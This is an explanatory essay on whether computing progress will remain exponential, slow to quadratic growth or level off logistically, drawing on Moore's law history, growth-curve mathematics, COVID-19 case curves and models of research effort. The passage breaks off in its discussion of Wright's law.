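# Will computing progress slow from exponential to quadratic growth, or level off along a logistic curve?

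## What is claimed, and how is progress in computing measured?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Transistors are the tiny electronic switches that make up a chip's logic and memory. Their number has kept roughly to that pace for more than fifty years, according to Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023). This growth is exponential, meaning that the number rises by the same proportion every year and so has a constant doubling time.

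Few people expect exponential growth in computing to last for ever. The usual guess is that it will turn out to be logistic growth, which starts out exponential, then slows and levels off at a ceiling, tracing an S-curve. A less familiar possibility is quadratic growth, in which the quantity rises with the square of the time since some starting point, so that it is four times as large after twice as long. Quadratic growth never reaches a ceiling, but each doubling takes longer than the one before.

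The answer may also depend on the measure used. "Progress in computing" can mean more transistors on a chip, more transistors per unit area, faster clocks or cheaper computation, and these have improved at different rates.

### From forecast to industry target

Gordon Moore, then director of research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, made his forecast by drawing a line through five data points from 1959 to 1964, as the Computer History Museum's *1965* recounts. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) tracked a narrower quantity than the later slogan suggests, the number of components per chip at which each component cost least. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them, but past a certain point defects spoil so many chips that the cost per component rises again. In 1965 the cheapest number was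 about 50 components per chip. It had roughly doubled every year, and Moore expected it to keep doing so for at least another decade, reaching 65,000 by 1975.

In a 1975 conference talk, *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore broke this growth down into its sources. Annual doubling implied a rise of about 65,000-fold since 1959 in the number of components on the most complex chips. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20 and finer lines for about 32. He credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", which mainly meant wasting less of the surface on insulation and wiring. Moore thought chip area and line width could keep improving at the same rate, but that cleverness could add at most another factor of four. He therefore forecast that the pace would slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade. This roughly matches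 his figures for area and line width, which together had given a 640-fold gain in 16 years, or one doubling every 21 months.

So the growth rate was due to fall by about half before the law took its present form, and growth at the slower rate was still exponential. A drop in the growth rate does not by itself show that growth has stopped being exponential.

People often quote a doubling time of 18 months instead, a figure with two separate origins. The economist Kenneth Flamm traces it to DRAM, the main working memory of computers. From the mid-1970s, a new generation of DRAM chips arrived every three years, with four times as many bits as the last. Intel's David House reached the same figure for chip performance, reasoning that transistors were becoming faster as well as more numerous.

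No law of physics requires any of these doublings. Zhang (2022), in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, calls Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy, since chip makers planned their research around the next doubling and then worked to meet it. *Moore's Law, past and future*, on the Soft Machines blog, describes it as an "organising principle for an industry and its supply chain". A shared target can hold a trend steady for as long as firms are able and willing to pay for it, but it doesn't show what shape the curve will take after that. Moore himself acknowledged that exponential growth would end in the title of a 2003 talk, "No Exponential is Forever: But 'Forever' Can Be Delayed" (quoted in Zhang, 2022).

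### Transistors, density, clock speed and price

Moore's law, strictly speaking, is about **transistors per chip**. A manufacturer can raise this number by shrinking the transistors or by making the die (the piece of silicon) bigger. *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (2019) found that transistor counts were still rising exponentially, but that shrinking alone could not have kept them on Moore's law. The largest dies among graphics processors (GPUs), the chips behind much of today's AI, had also been growing. The extreme case is Cerebras's Wafer-Scale Engine, which has 1.2 trillion transistors. That is 75 times the 16 billion that H. Kressel, in a chapter for the OECD, gives for a chip not much larger than a thumbnail. eeNews Europe's *How long has the semiconductor industry got?* notes that the engine has a larger die but no change in density. Packaging also makes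 transistors per chip harder to count. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI processor, combines several pieces of silicon on a shared base, so its total depends on which pieces are counted as part of the chip.

**Transistor density** is the number of transistors per unit of chip area, which removes the effect of bigger dies. Zhang considers it more meaningful than transistor count. The two are easy to confuse. For example, Our World in Data introduces a chart of transistors per circuit as a chart of "transistor density".

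Transistor density can't be read from the names of manufacturing generations ("5 nm", "2 nm"), which no longer match any real length on the chip. *Moore's Law, past and future* instead multiplies the spacing between neighbouring wires by the spacing between neighbouring transistor gates, which approximates the smallest area a transistor can occupy. Density growth has clearly slowed, and Zhang puts the doubling time at more than three years. The slowdown may partly reflect changed priorities as well as a physical obstacle. According to a LessWrong post, *the pace of progress 4 years later*, the industry's own roadmap attributes the slower shrinking partly to better packaging and to designing circuits and manufacturing processes jointly. Both reduce the need to bring the wires closer together.

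**Clock speed**, the number of cycles a processor runs per second, diverged most sharply from the other measures. For about thirty years engineers relied on Dennard scaling, the rule that smaller transistors use proportionally less power, so a chip could run faster without running hotter. Zhang calculates that each new generation raised clock speed by about 40 percent and roughly doubled the number of transistors. Under Pollack's rule, a rule of thumb that the performance of a processor design rises with the square root of its transistor count, the extra transistors added another 41 percent. Together, the two gains doubled performance along with the transistor count (1.4 × 1.41 ≈ 2).

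Clock speeds climbed from about 5 megahertz in 1981 to about 2 gigahertz in 2000, then levelled off near 3.5 gigahertz because of heat. Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber date the break to 2004 in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014). Transistor counts still kept rising, because manufacturers began to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. Extra cores help only where a program can split its work among them. If a tenth of the work has to run in sequence, no number of cores will make the program more than ten times faster. According to Farsight's *Are we at the end of Moore's law*, single-core performance grew by 52 percent a year between 1986 and 2001 but by only 3.5 percent a year by 2018. Performance doubles in about 20 months at the first rate and about 20 years at the second.

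**Computation per dollar**, or price-performance, is computing speed divided by inflation-adjusted price. It is probably what most buyers care about, and it reflects everything from transistor size to factory costs and competition. Muehlhauser and Rieber compiled figures for instructions per second per dollar and found that the measure was still growing exponentially in 2014, ten years after clock speed had stalled, but they were unsure how long this could continue. One of their worries was "dark silicon", the share of a chip that must stay off at any moment to keep the rest from overheating.

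Their figures for memory and storage were less regular. The capacity of DRAM chips quadrupled every three years for two decades, doubled every two years from 1998, and then doubled only once between 2006 and 2010. Growth in DRAM capacity per dollar slowed as well. Doubling times lengthen like this on a quadratic curve, but also on a logistic curve as it nears its ceiling. The cost of SRAM, a faster kind of memory, fell steeply in the 1980s and more slowly afterwards. Hard drives became cheaper at an exponential rate for about 30 years until October 2011, when floods in Thailand destroyed several factories. Prices rose for a while and then stayed comparatively flat, a change nobody could have predicted from the physics of magnetic disks.

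Price-performance also depends on what counts as a computation. According to *Moore's Law, past and future*, much of the H100's advantage over earlier chips comes from more efficient ways of representing numbers, and only a fraction from smaller transistors. Someone who needs the older, more precise arithmetic will see a smaller gain for the same money.

### The quadratic claim

In its strict form the claim is that, from some date onward, a named measure of computing grows in proportion to the square of the time since a stated origin. Leave out any of these details and it predicts very little. Take the origin. If it is 1965, the measure grows 2.25-fold between 2025 and 2055. If it is 2005, it grows 6.25-fold over the same thirty years. (A doubling every two years would give a factor of about 33,000.)

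The choice of measure matters even more, though less for exponential growth than for quadratic, because the square root of an exponential is another exponential with half the growth rate. If the number of transistors in a processor core grew with the square of time, and performance at a fixed clock speed still rose with the square root of that number (Pollack's rule), performance would grow only linearly. Progress in the same chips would then be quadratic if measured by transistor count and linear if measured by performance.

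The loose form of the claim is that growth becomes polynomial, meaning proportional to a fixed power of time, and has no upper limit. Quadratic growth is then one case among many, alongside linear and cubic growth. This version is easier to defend and much harder to refute.

Nobody seems to have forecast either quadratic or logistic growth for chips. The closest wording comes from an online exchange about the far future, *If your civilization expands at a cubic rate through the universe*. One participant pictures a civilisation spreading through space as a hollow shell, leaving its exhausted centre behind, and concludes that "we'll be experiencing quadratic, not cubic growth". The person replying accepts the correction but applies the square only to stored memories, and expects energy use and computing power to grow linearly. A 2006 mailing-list post, *Natural Boundaries of Exponential Grow*,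 similarly argues that a civilisation's available energy can increase only with the cube of time. These arguments concern the volume of space within reach and have no direct bearing on what a chip factory will achieve in 2040.

*Discovering a Regularity* (2019), which fits curves to 800 years of small-arms technology, uses the term "quadratic exponential" for a curve whose logarithm grows with the square of time. Its growth rate rises every year, so it grows faster than an exponential, while quadratic growth, despite the similar name, is slower.

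### The rival forecasts

Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who wrote *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), is the best-known defender of continued exponential growth. He grants that every individual technology reaches its limits, but argues that a new one then takes over and renews the exponential, as integrated circuits did after vacuum tubes and single transistors. His candidates to follow today's chips include three-dimensional circuits, DNA computing and quantum computing. Because his claim is about computation in general, slower growth in transistor density does not refute it, but it does require a successor to arrive in time to keep growth exponential.

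Kurzweil has also written that "every aspect of information and information technology is growing at an exponential pace". Muehlhauser and Rieber show that this cannot be literally true, and that he knew of exceptions such as clock speed. They suspect he uses the word "exponential" loosely, and they describe a dispute in which this caused confusion. The researcher Ilkka Tuomi had questioned whether the trends in computing were strictly exponential. Kurzweil answered as though Tuomi had called them linear, which he had not. Growth can be faster than linear without being exponential, as quadratic growth is. Kurzweil compared a computer he had used at MIT in 1967, which ran a quarter of a million instructions per second and cost several million dollars, with his latest one, which ran a billion and cost $2,000. That is millions of times more computation per dollar, but one can draw an exponential,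 a quadratic or a logistic curve through any two rising points, so the comparison doesn't show that the growth was exponential.

Vipul Naik's *Supply, demand, and technological progress* (2014) lists several possible paths besides Kurzweil's exponential growth: growth that slows to a linear pace, growth that converges on a maximum, and growth that halts because too few customers want anything better. He does not include quadratic growth.

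Some recent evidence supports linear growth. eeNews Europe reports a study in which transistor density grew linearly over the past decade, a substantial departure from the exponential growth of Moore's law. *Moore's Law, past and future* also describes growth as "fundamentally linear", but it is referring to the total computing power that companies gain by buying more chips. That is right if companies spend the same amount each year, but not if their spending grows.

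The case for levelling off usually starts from physics. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* argues that theoretical limits to computation must end exponential growth, and relatively soon. Even if this is right, it is an argument only against exponential growth, because quadratic growth could continue for decades before it came near such a limit.

Naik argues that a halt in progress would come from limited demand. Steady exponential growth would need customers who always want a fixed proportion more than they have, and he doubts that such customers exist. His 270-megabyte hard disk filled up with ordinary documents in the 1990s, but he was in no hurry to buy another disk after his 500-gigabyte one. When he wrote, a one-terabyte flash drive cost about $3,000, and the friends he asked would have paid between $45 and $85. His argument is convincing for home storage in 2014,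 but it no longer fits processors, because AI has produced exponentially growing demand for computing power. The open question now is whether supply can keep up.

The closest published alternative to the quadratic claim is Zhang's proposal that the logarithm of transistor density grows as t/ln t, where t is the number of years since 1943. This curve fits none of Naik's categories. Like quadratic growth, it has a falling growth rate and no ceiling, but it eventually overtakes every fixed power of time, including the square. Zhang fits the same form to processor performance, energy efficiency and the combined speed of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, and "cautiously" bets that it will hold for another 20 years.

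## How does quadratic growth differ from exponential and logistic growth?

Growth curves differ in how their growth rates change as time passes and the quantity gets larger. A falling growth rate and the lack of a ceiling aren't enough to identify quadratic growth, because Zhang's curve has both features too.

### The three formulas

Let y be a quantity, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and t the time in years. Then dy/dt is the amount added per year, and the growth rate is that amount divided by y.

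In **exponential growth** the amount added is proportional to what is already there:

dy/dt = g·y, with the solution y = y₀·e^(gt)

Here y₀ is the level at t = 0, and the growth rate is the constant g. A doubling every two years means g = ln 2 / 2, or about 0.35 per year. (Because this rate compounds continuously, the rise over a full year is 41 percent.)

**Logistic growth** has an extra factor that slows it down as y approaches the ceiling K:

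dy/dt = r·y·(1 − y/K), with the solution y = K / (1 + (K/y₀ − 1)·e^(−rt))

In logistic growth, the relative growth rate is r(1 − y/K), where K is the ceiling. While y is a small fraction of K, this rate is almost equal to r, and the curve is hard to tell from an exponential. The rate drops to half of r when y reaches half of K, and to zero at K. The amount added per year peaks when y is half of K, and y can't double from that point on.

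**Quadratic growth** depends on the time since an origin t₀:

y = a·(t − t₀)², so that dy/dt = 2a·(t − t₀)

Under quadratic growth, the amount added per year rises by the same step each year. Dividing that amount by y gives a growth rate of 2/(t − t₀). The constant a cancels out, so the growth rate depends only on the time since the origin. It is 20 percent per year after ten years, 10 percent after twenty and 5 percent after forty.

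In quadratic growth, y never levels off, even though its growth rate falls towards zero, because the rate falls slowly enough. Each time the period since the origin doubles, y quadruples, and this can go on for ever. If the growth rate fell by a fixed percentage every year instead, all future growth would multiply y by only a finite factor, so y would approach a ceiling.

### One family of curves

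The exponential and the quadratic both belong to a family with a single differential equation:

dy/dt = c·y^(1−λ)

The growth rate is c·y^(−λ), so the shape parameter λ measures how strongly growth slows as the quantity gets larger. With λ = 0 it doesn't slow at all, and the curve is exponential. With λ = 1/2 the growth rate halves whenever y quadruples, and the curve is quadratic. With λ = 1 growth is linear. The general solution is

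y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

where β equals c and α sets the level at t = 0. Differentiating the solution gives β·y^(1−λ), as the equation requires. As λ approaches zero, the solution approaches the exponential e^(α+βt).

In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) used this formula to study six long records of computing, storage and communication, and estimated a negative λ for each. A negative λ means the growth rate rises with the level. The formula then gives an infinite value at a finite date, so a real trend must leave the curve before then.

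They also derived the formula from a simple model of innovation, in which each advance has many independent requirements and arrives only when the slowest of them is complete. Growth is exponential if very long delays are rare enough, and quadratic if the chance that a requirement is still unmet after time t falls only as 1/t². The model's weak point is its assumption that the unit cost of a technology equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the advance has arrived. This assumption makes the costs of independent technologies add up, but no direct evidence supports it.

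Economists use a version of the same family of curves. Groth, Koch and Steger (2009), in *When economic growth is less than exponential*, call it "regular growth" and call λ the damping coefficient. They complain that growth theory treats anything slower than exponential growth as stagnation, although a range of curves lies between the two. They fitted the formula to post-war GDP per person in a sample of rich countries and found damping coefficients from 0.17 for the United Kingdom to 1.43 for Germany, which correspond to growth exponents of about 5.9 and 0.7. The formula fit very well, but they don't claim that it is better than the usual account, in which these economies were settling into exponential growth.

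A quadratic growth curve reaches zero at its origin and makes no sense before it, so it can't describe the whole of history. Groth and colleagues respond to this objection that a growth law need only hold for one period, with its own institutions. Anyone who expects computing to become quadratic after decades of exponential growth can make the same argument.

Epidemiologists write the equation as C′ = r·C^p, where C is the total number of cases so far and p = 1 − λ. Viboud, Simonsen and Chowell (2015), in *A generalized-growth model to characterize the early ascending phase of infectious disease*, introduced it for outbreaks whose early growth is slower than exponential. At p = 0.5, the number of new cases rises linearly and the total rises quadratically. Chowell and Viboud (2016), in *Is it growing exponentially fast?*, list estimates of p above 0.85 for plague in Bombay in 1905 and influenza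 in San Francisco in 1918, an average of about 0.6 for Ebola across districts of West Africa, and about 0.5 for HIV/AIDS in Japan. *Power law behaviour in the saturation regime of fatality curves* points out that values above 1, which correspond to a negative λ, make no sense for a disease because the number of cases would become infinite in a finite time.

Even a small λ matters in a forecast. Chowell and Viboud simulated outbreaks with p = 0.96, fitted an exponential to the first 15 days and found that its forecasts were badly wrong within the next 15. With their starting values of one case and r = 0.4 per day, the formula gives about 18,000 cases after 30 days, while an exponential with the same initial growth rate gives about 163,000.

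The logistic curve lies outside the λ family, but adding the factor (1 − C/K), where K is the ceiling, connects them. *Transmission dynamics and control of COVID-19 in Chile, March-October, 2020* uses the resulting equation, dC/dt = r·C^p·(1 − C/K). Setting p = 1 gives the ordinary logistic, and removing the ceiling gives the λ family. With p = 1/2 and a high ceiling, growth is quadratic for a long time and then levels off.

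### How the doubling time changes

The doubling time is ln 2 divided by the growth rate. For a quadratic this comes to

ln 2 / (2/(t − t₀)) = (ln 2 / 2)·(t − t₀) ≈ 0.35·(t − t₀)

The doubling time therefore lengthens by about 0.35 years, or four months, every year. This rate identifies quadratic growth and doesn't depend on the origin, the units or the level reached. For growth exponent n, the growth rate is n/(t − t₀) and the doubling time lengthens by ln 2 / n per year, which is about 0.69 years for linear growth and 0.23 for cubic. In terms of the shape parameter λ, it lengthens by λ·ln 2 per year, which is zero for an exponential.

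The next doubling actually takes somewhat longer than this doubling time, because the growth rate keeps falling. Under quadratic growth, the next doubling takes the time since the origin multiplied by √2 − 1, or about 0.41, and each doubling takes about 1.41 times as long as the one before.

On a logistic curve with ceiling K, the doubling time lengthens by ln 2 · y/(K − y) years per year, and this rate rises as y grows. It is 0.007 when y is at 1 percent of the ceiling, 0.69 at half the ceiling and more than 6 at 90 percent. At one third of the ceiling it is 0.35, the same as for a quadratic, so a few years of data with a rate near 0.35 could come from either curve. The data would favour the quadratic only if the rate stayed near 0.35 while the quantity grew several-fold.

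### A worked comparison

Suppose some measure of computing doubles every two years until a certain date, then either continues as before or switches to quadratic or logistic growth. For a fair comparison, every curve should have the same level and growth rate at the switch. Let that level equal 1, and let s be the number of years since the switch.

The exponential is then 2^(s/2). The quadratic's growth rate at the switch must equal g, about 0.35, so its origin is 2/g, or about 5.8 years, before the switch, and its formula is (1 + gs/2)². The logistic also needs a ceiling, set here at 100 times the starting level. Its r is slightly above g because the ceiling already slows growth by one percent at the switch.

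| Years since the switch | Exponential | Logistic (ceiling 100) | Quadratic | Doubling time on the quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 years |
| 10 | 32 | 25 | 7.5 | 5.5 years |
| 20 | 1,024 | 92 | 20 | 8.9 years |
| 30 | 32,768 | 100 | 38 | 12.4 years |

The quadratic falls behind the logistic immediately. After ten years it is less than a third as high, and the ceiling has only just begun to slow the logistic. From about year 16 the quadratic grows faster in percentage terms, but by then the logistic is at about 73 and the quadratic at 14. The quadratic doesn't overtake until (1 + gs/2)² reaches the logistic's ceiling of 100, which takes 18/g, or about 52 years.

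Quadratic growth has no ceiling, but in this example it stays behind logistic growth for the first half-century. The length of that lag depends heavily on the height of the logistic ceiling. With a ceiling at 10 times the starting level, the quadratic curve overtakes the logistic one after about 12 years, and with a ceiling at 1,000 times, it takes about 177 years. For a forecast of the next few decades, the height of the ceiling therefore matters more than whether there is one.

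A smooth switch also restricts where the quadratic's origin can lie. For a quadratic to continue smoothly from a two-year doubling time in 2025, its origin would have to be in 2019. A quadratic with its origin in 1965 would have a doubling time of about 21 years by 2025, which is too long to match.

### A real case: COVID-19 in China

Confirmed cases of COVID-19 in Hubei, the Chinese province at the centre of the first outbreak, grew exponentially in early January 2020. Maier and Brockmann (2020), in *Effective containment explains subexponential growth in recent confirmed COVID-19 cases in China*, found that between 24 January and 9 February the total instead grew as a power of time, with an exponent of 2.32. In the other affected provinces combined, the exponent was 1.92 from the start of reporting on 21 January until 2 February, with no earlier exponential phase. Exponents for individual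 provinces ranged from 1.45 in Chongqing to 2.75 in Jiangxi, with a typical value of 2.1 ± 0.3. Quadratic growth, which has an exponent of exactly 2, is therefore only an approximation of the pattern across provinces.

This growth was fast, with cases outside Hubei rising from 60 on 21 January to 6,000 twelve days later. A quadratic can rise a hundredfold that quickly only near its origin, where it is zero, and a quadratic through those two figures has its origin little more than a day before 21 January.

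Maier and Brockmann explain the pattern by extending the standard epidemic model, which divides people into those who can still catch the disease, those who are infected and those who no longer take part in its spread. Isolating the sick gives each of them less time to infect others. This lowers the growth rate, but growth stays exponential as long as each case leads to more than one new case. China also closed universities and businesses and asked everyone to stay at home, which shielded healthy people from infection. In the model, these measures shield a fixed percentage of the remaining susceptible people each day, so each infected person meets fewer and fewer people they could infect.

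The February preprint *Effective containment explains sub-exponential growth in confirmed cases of recent COVID-19 outbreak* calculates how containment affects the early growth of infections. Quarantining the sick only lowers the growth rate by a constant, but shielding the healthy lowers it by an amount that increases with time, so the growth rate keeps falling and the curve changes shape.

This argument gives no reason for the exponent to be exactly two. In the model, cases grow roughly as a power law for a limited time, about eleven days in Hubei, and then approach a ceiling. Fitted to data from before 12 February, the model predicted final totals of 51,000 cases in Hubei and 12,600 in the rest of mainland China. These were only 4 and 7 percent too low, excluding the cases that Hubei added on 12 February when it widened its definition. The counts had already begun to fall below the power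 law by then, so the data used for the fit contained some sign of the ceiling. According to the paper, other factors, such as reporting delays, may also have helped shape the curve. Still, within three months the same count had grown exponentially, then roughly quadratically, and then hardly at all, so a quadratic phase is not evidence against a later ceiling.

A different curve also fits much of the same data. *Generalized logistic growth modeling of the COVID-19 outbreak* found that outside Hubei the daily growth rate fell exponentially from 25 January to 14 February, by about 15 percent a day. At that pace, the rate falls to about 1/23 of its initial value over the 20 days, whereas on a quadratic with its origin on 20 January it would have fallen only to 1/5. Short records can fit both curves because the two are much closer together in the first week or so.

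Another explanation is geometric, and it does produce exactly quadratic growth. Brandenburg (2020), in *Piecewise quadratic growth during the 2019 novel coronavirus epidemic*, assumes that the disease has spread as far as it can inside a patch and now spreads only at the edge. The edge's length is proportional to the square root of the area, so dN/dt is proportional to √N, which is the family's equation with λ = 1/2. He applied this to deaths, which he considered more reliable than case counts. From 20 January the square root of the death toll rose by one every 0.7 days, and a quadratic fitted the toll to within about 4 percent for some 30 days. An exponential fitted to a single week was off by about 8 percent.

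Deaths worldwide then grew almost exponentially for about 20 days in March and early April, before returning to quadratic growth, with the square root of the death count rising seven or eight times as fast as before. Brandenburg attributes the jump to new hotspots, each with its own edge. In *Quadratic growth during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Brandenburg, 2022), he attributes a later slowdown to hotspots merging, which shortens their combined edge. By the end of 2022, he needed five stretches with different slopes to fit the data, and a quadratic with that much freedom can fit many curves. He also concedes that it is "not evident" that the disease spread in patches.

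An exponent near 2 is not enough to predict whether growth will last, because shielding healthy people and spreading at the edge both produce one. Growth soon stops when healthy people are shielded, but spreading at the edge continues for as long as there is new ground to cover.

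## Could slower growth in research and production make progress quadratic?

Chips improve because engineers find ways to make transistors smaller and because factories get better at making whatever they produce in large numbers. Economists have a simple model of each process, in which progress depends on either the total research done so far or the total units made so far. For decades both totals grew exponentially, and chips improved exponentially too. If research budgets or factory output levelled off, either model would predict growth as a fixed power of time, but that growth would be quadratic only under particular conditions.

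### The rising cost of each doubling

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) compared Moore's law with the research that sustained it between 1971 and 2014. They assumed, rather than estimated, that the number of transistors per chip doubled every two years, which is about 35 percent growth a year. Research effort rose 18-fold over the period, or 6.8 percent a year. The same percentage growth in transistors therefore took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

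To measure effort, they added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment. They included once-important firms such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor, because leaving them out would have understated early research and overstated its later growth. For conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba, they used patent records to estimate how much of the research budget went to semiconductors. They then divided the total by the average income of American men with a college degree, which gives roughly the number of graduates the industry could have hired with its research budget.

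Their model of research is

growth rate of A = α·S·A^(−β)

where A is the number of transistors per chip, S is research effort and α is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly research gets harder as chips improve. If β were zero, a constant number of researchers could keep chips growing exponentially for ever.

If A grew at a constant rate, then S·A^(−β) was constant too, so S must have grown β times as fast as A. That gives β = 6.8/35, or 0.19, which Bloom and colleagues round to 0.2. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) uses the same value. At that value, each doubling of the transistor count raises the research needed for the next doubling by about 15 percent.

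This penalty is mild compared with those in other fields. Bloom and colleagues put β at 3.4 for the productivity of the whole American economy and between 4.5 and 7.2 for corn yields. The productivity of chip research halved every ten years mainly because effort grew so fast that the industry quickly reached harder problems. Bloom and colleagues think the industry kept paying because chips are useful almost everywhere, so demand for better ones was strong enough to justify the cost.

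### What happens if research effort stops growing

Multiplying both sides of the research equation by A gives

dA/dt = αS·A^(1−β)

If S is constant, this is the λ family of curves again, with λ = β, so the growth exponent is 1/β, or about 5. For an initial growth rate g, the solution is A = A₀·(1 + βgt)^(1/β). Every curve in the table starts with a growth rate of 35 percent a year.

| Years of constant effort | If growth stayed exponential (β = 0) | Estimated β of 0.2 | Quadratic (β = 0.5) |
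|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33 | 14 | 7.6 |
| 20 | 1,097 | 80 | 20 |
| 30 | 36,316 | 286 | 39 |

If research effort stopped growing, progress in chips would therefore slow a great deal, but much less than under quadratic growth. After ten years, the doubling time would be 3.4 years, compared with 5.4 years under quadratic growth.

With β at 0.2, research effort would have to shrink for growth to be quadratic. When effort S changes over time, the equation makes A^β rise in proportion to the research accumulated since the start, so A eventually grows as accumulated research to the power 1/β. If effort rises linearly, accumulated research grows with the square of time and the growth exponent is 10. For an exponent of 2, effort has to fall in proportion to time^(−0.6), counting time from the quadratic's origin. From the starting point in the table, that means a cut of 45 percent over ten years and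 two thirds over thirty. An industry in long decline might cut research this much, but firms that merely stopped expanding their laboratories would not.

Slower exponential growth in effort doesn't produce a quadratic either. Suppose effort grew at 3.5 percent a year instead of 7. Growth in transistors would gradually fall from 35 percent a year to 17.5 percent, or one doubling every four years, and stay there. The decline would take decades, and growth would still be about 23 percent after 20 years. Someone who looked only at those 20 years would see the doubling time lengthen steadily and could easily mistake the curve for a power of time.

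### How far to trust the estimate

The growth exponent depends on β, and the estimate of β depends on whose research is counted. When Bloom and colleagues weighted each firm's research budget by its share of semiconductor patents, effort rose 8-fold, which implies a β of 0.14 and a growth exponent of about 7. A broader measure that gave less weight to conglomerates and to newer makers of memory chips rose 26-fold, for an exponent of 4.6. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold rise and an exponent of 2.6, close to quadratic. But Intel accounted for only 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971, so this figure mostly reflects the growth of one company. For β to reach 0.5, the value that gives quadratic growth, the whole industry's effort would have had to grow about 1,850-fold.

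They also tried allowing for duplicated work, since twice as many researchers may produce less than twice as many advances. Raising effort to the power of 3/4 lowers β to about 0.15, which again moves the exponent away from two.

Errors in measuring chip growth could move the estimate the other way. If the true doubling time had been three years instead of two, with the same research, β would be 0.29 and the exponent 3.4. This matters for transistor density, which has recently grown more slowly than the number of transistors per chip. But to raise β to 0.5, density would have to have doubled only about every five years, on average, since 1971.

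Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) give the most detailed criticism of the study in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*. They point out that Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage. One could equally define it as something that adds a fixed number of transistors. Transistors were being added about 1.16 million times faster in 2014 than in 1971, so by this definition researchers had become 64,000 times more productive, instead of 18 times less productive.

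This is a fair objection to the paper's title, but it doesn't change the forecast. Both figures describe the same data and fit the same equation. With β at 0.2, the percentage growth per researcher falls as A^(−0.2), while the number of transistors added per researcher rises as A^0.8. Guzey and colleagues accept that how an idea is defined doesn't affect whether a constant number of researchers can sustain exponential growth.

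One of their examples is a "quadratic idea", a coating that lets engineers shave a fixed thickness off every side of a transistor. They say the number of transistors in a given area would then increase quadratically. But with a steady supply of such ideas, density would grow faster than exponentially (λ = −1/2). Each idea would reduce the transistor's width by the same amount, so the width would reach zero after a finite number of ideas, and density varies as one over the square of the width. For quadratic growth, each idea would have to let engineers fit a fixed number of extra transistors along each edge of the chip.

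Their objection to the 18-fold figure matters more. Patent weighting already lowers it to 8. If semiconductor research now covers twice as many other products, such as solar cells and sensors, the figure falls to 4. If the typical researcher also fell from the 99.75th to the 99.25th percentile of ability as the best people left for software, they estimate another fourfold reduction, which would eliminate the increase. Adding a penalty for old and bureaucratic firms would imply that ideas are easier to find now than in 1971.

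They present this as a hypothetical exercise and themselves find it implausible that doubling the transistor count took no more researchers in 2014 than in 1971. Bloom and his co-authors asked in reply whether anyone believes that the number of researchers of constant quality working on Moore's law was the same in 1975 as in 2005. That is a good answer to the claim that effort did not grow at all, but effort could still have grown by much less than 18-fold. Who is right hardly matters for the quadratic claim, because all these corrections lower β and so raise the growth exponent. If effort rose 4-fold, for example, the exponent would be about 11.

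A harder problem is that the estimate of β comes from 1971 to 2014, when effort and transistor counts both grew exponentially. Nobody has observed what the industry achieves with constant effort. β could also rise as transistors approach the size of atoms, and the estimate would not reflect that rise.

### Would research effort hold steady?

Jones argues that research effort can't grow faster than the population forever. An industry can raise its effort by 7 percent a year while it draws people from elsewhere and a larger share of the world's population goes into research, but neither shift can continue indefinitely. Better education doesn't remove the limit, in his view, because a fixed number of years at school raises each researcher's productivity by a fixed amount. If effort in chips eventually grew by 1 percent a year, transistor counts would grow by about 5 percent a year and double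 every 14 years. With no population growth, progress would follow the power law for constant effort.

Groth and colleagues studied this situation using a standard growth model with a constant labour force. They found that knowledge grows as time to the power 1/β, in the notation used here, so growth is quadratic only when β = 0.5.

Their result also depends on people valuing the future as highly as the present. If they discount the future at all, the best plan in the model is to move workers out of research as its returns fall, until everyone works in production and progress stops. Private firms certainly discount the future, which gives some reason to expect research effort to shrink once growth has slowed. That would lower the exponent from 5. But because progress in the model eventually stops, any quadratic growth would be temporary.

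The wider economy may already have stopped growing exponentially. Philippon (2022) argued in *Additive Growth* that total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain, grows linearly, along a line that became steeper in the early 1800s and again around 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) tested this more formally in *Is Growth Additive?* by fitting a straight line and an exponential curve to American data from 1947 to 1983. The line predicted the next 36 years well, but the exponential forecast was far too high. Across 23 countries, the exponential model's ten-year forecast errors were 30 to 60 percent larger than the linear model's.

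A commenter in *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear* cites a critique of the 2022 paper. According to the critique, exponentials do better over the long run, and the linear fit's recent success comes mainly from how the test treats random errors. In the 2026 paper, each curve has its own model of random shocks, and the line still does better. According to the same paper, though, the data can't rule out curves that bend upwards less strongly than an exponential. Quadratic growth could be one of these curves.

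None of this applies directly to chips. Productivity covers everything from haircuts to steel, and Guzey and colleagues note that transistor counts are the only series in the Bloom study that grew exponentially. Crop yields and life expectancy rose roughly linearly even though research on them expanded greatly. Chips have been the exception, which makes a future slowdown easier to believe but is little help in predicting its shape.

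### Learning from production

The production argument starts from Wright's law, which goes back to a 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing. Unit cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, or

unit cost = c·Z^(−w)

where Z is the number of units made so far, c is a constant and w is the learning exponent. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated w for 51 products. It was 0.849 for transistors, from 38 years of data, and 0.680 for DRAM. These values mean that each doubling of cumulative production cut the cost of a transistor by 44 percent and the cost of DRAM by 38 percent. Solar panels, a famous example of learning, managed only 23 percent.

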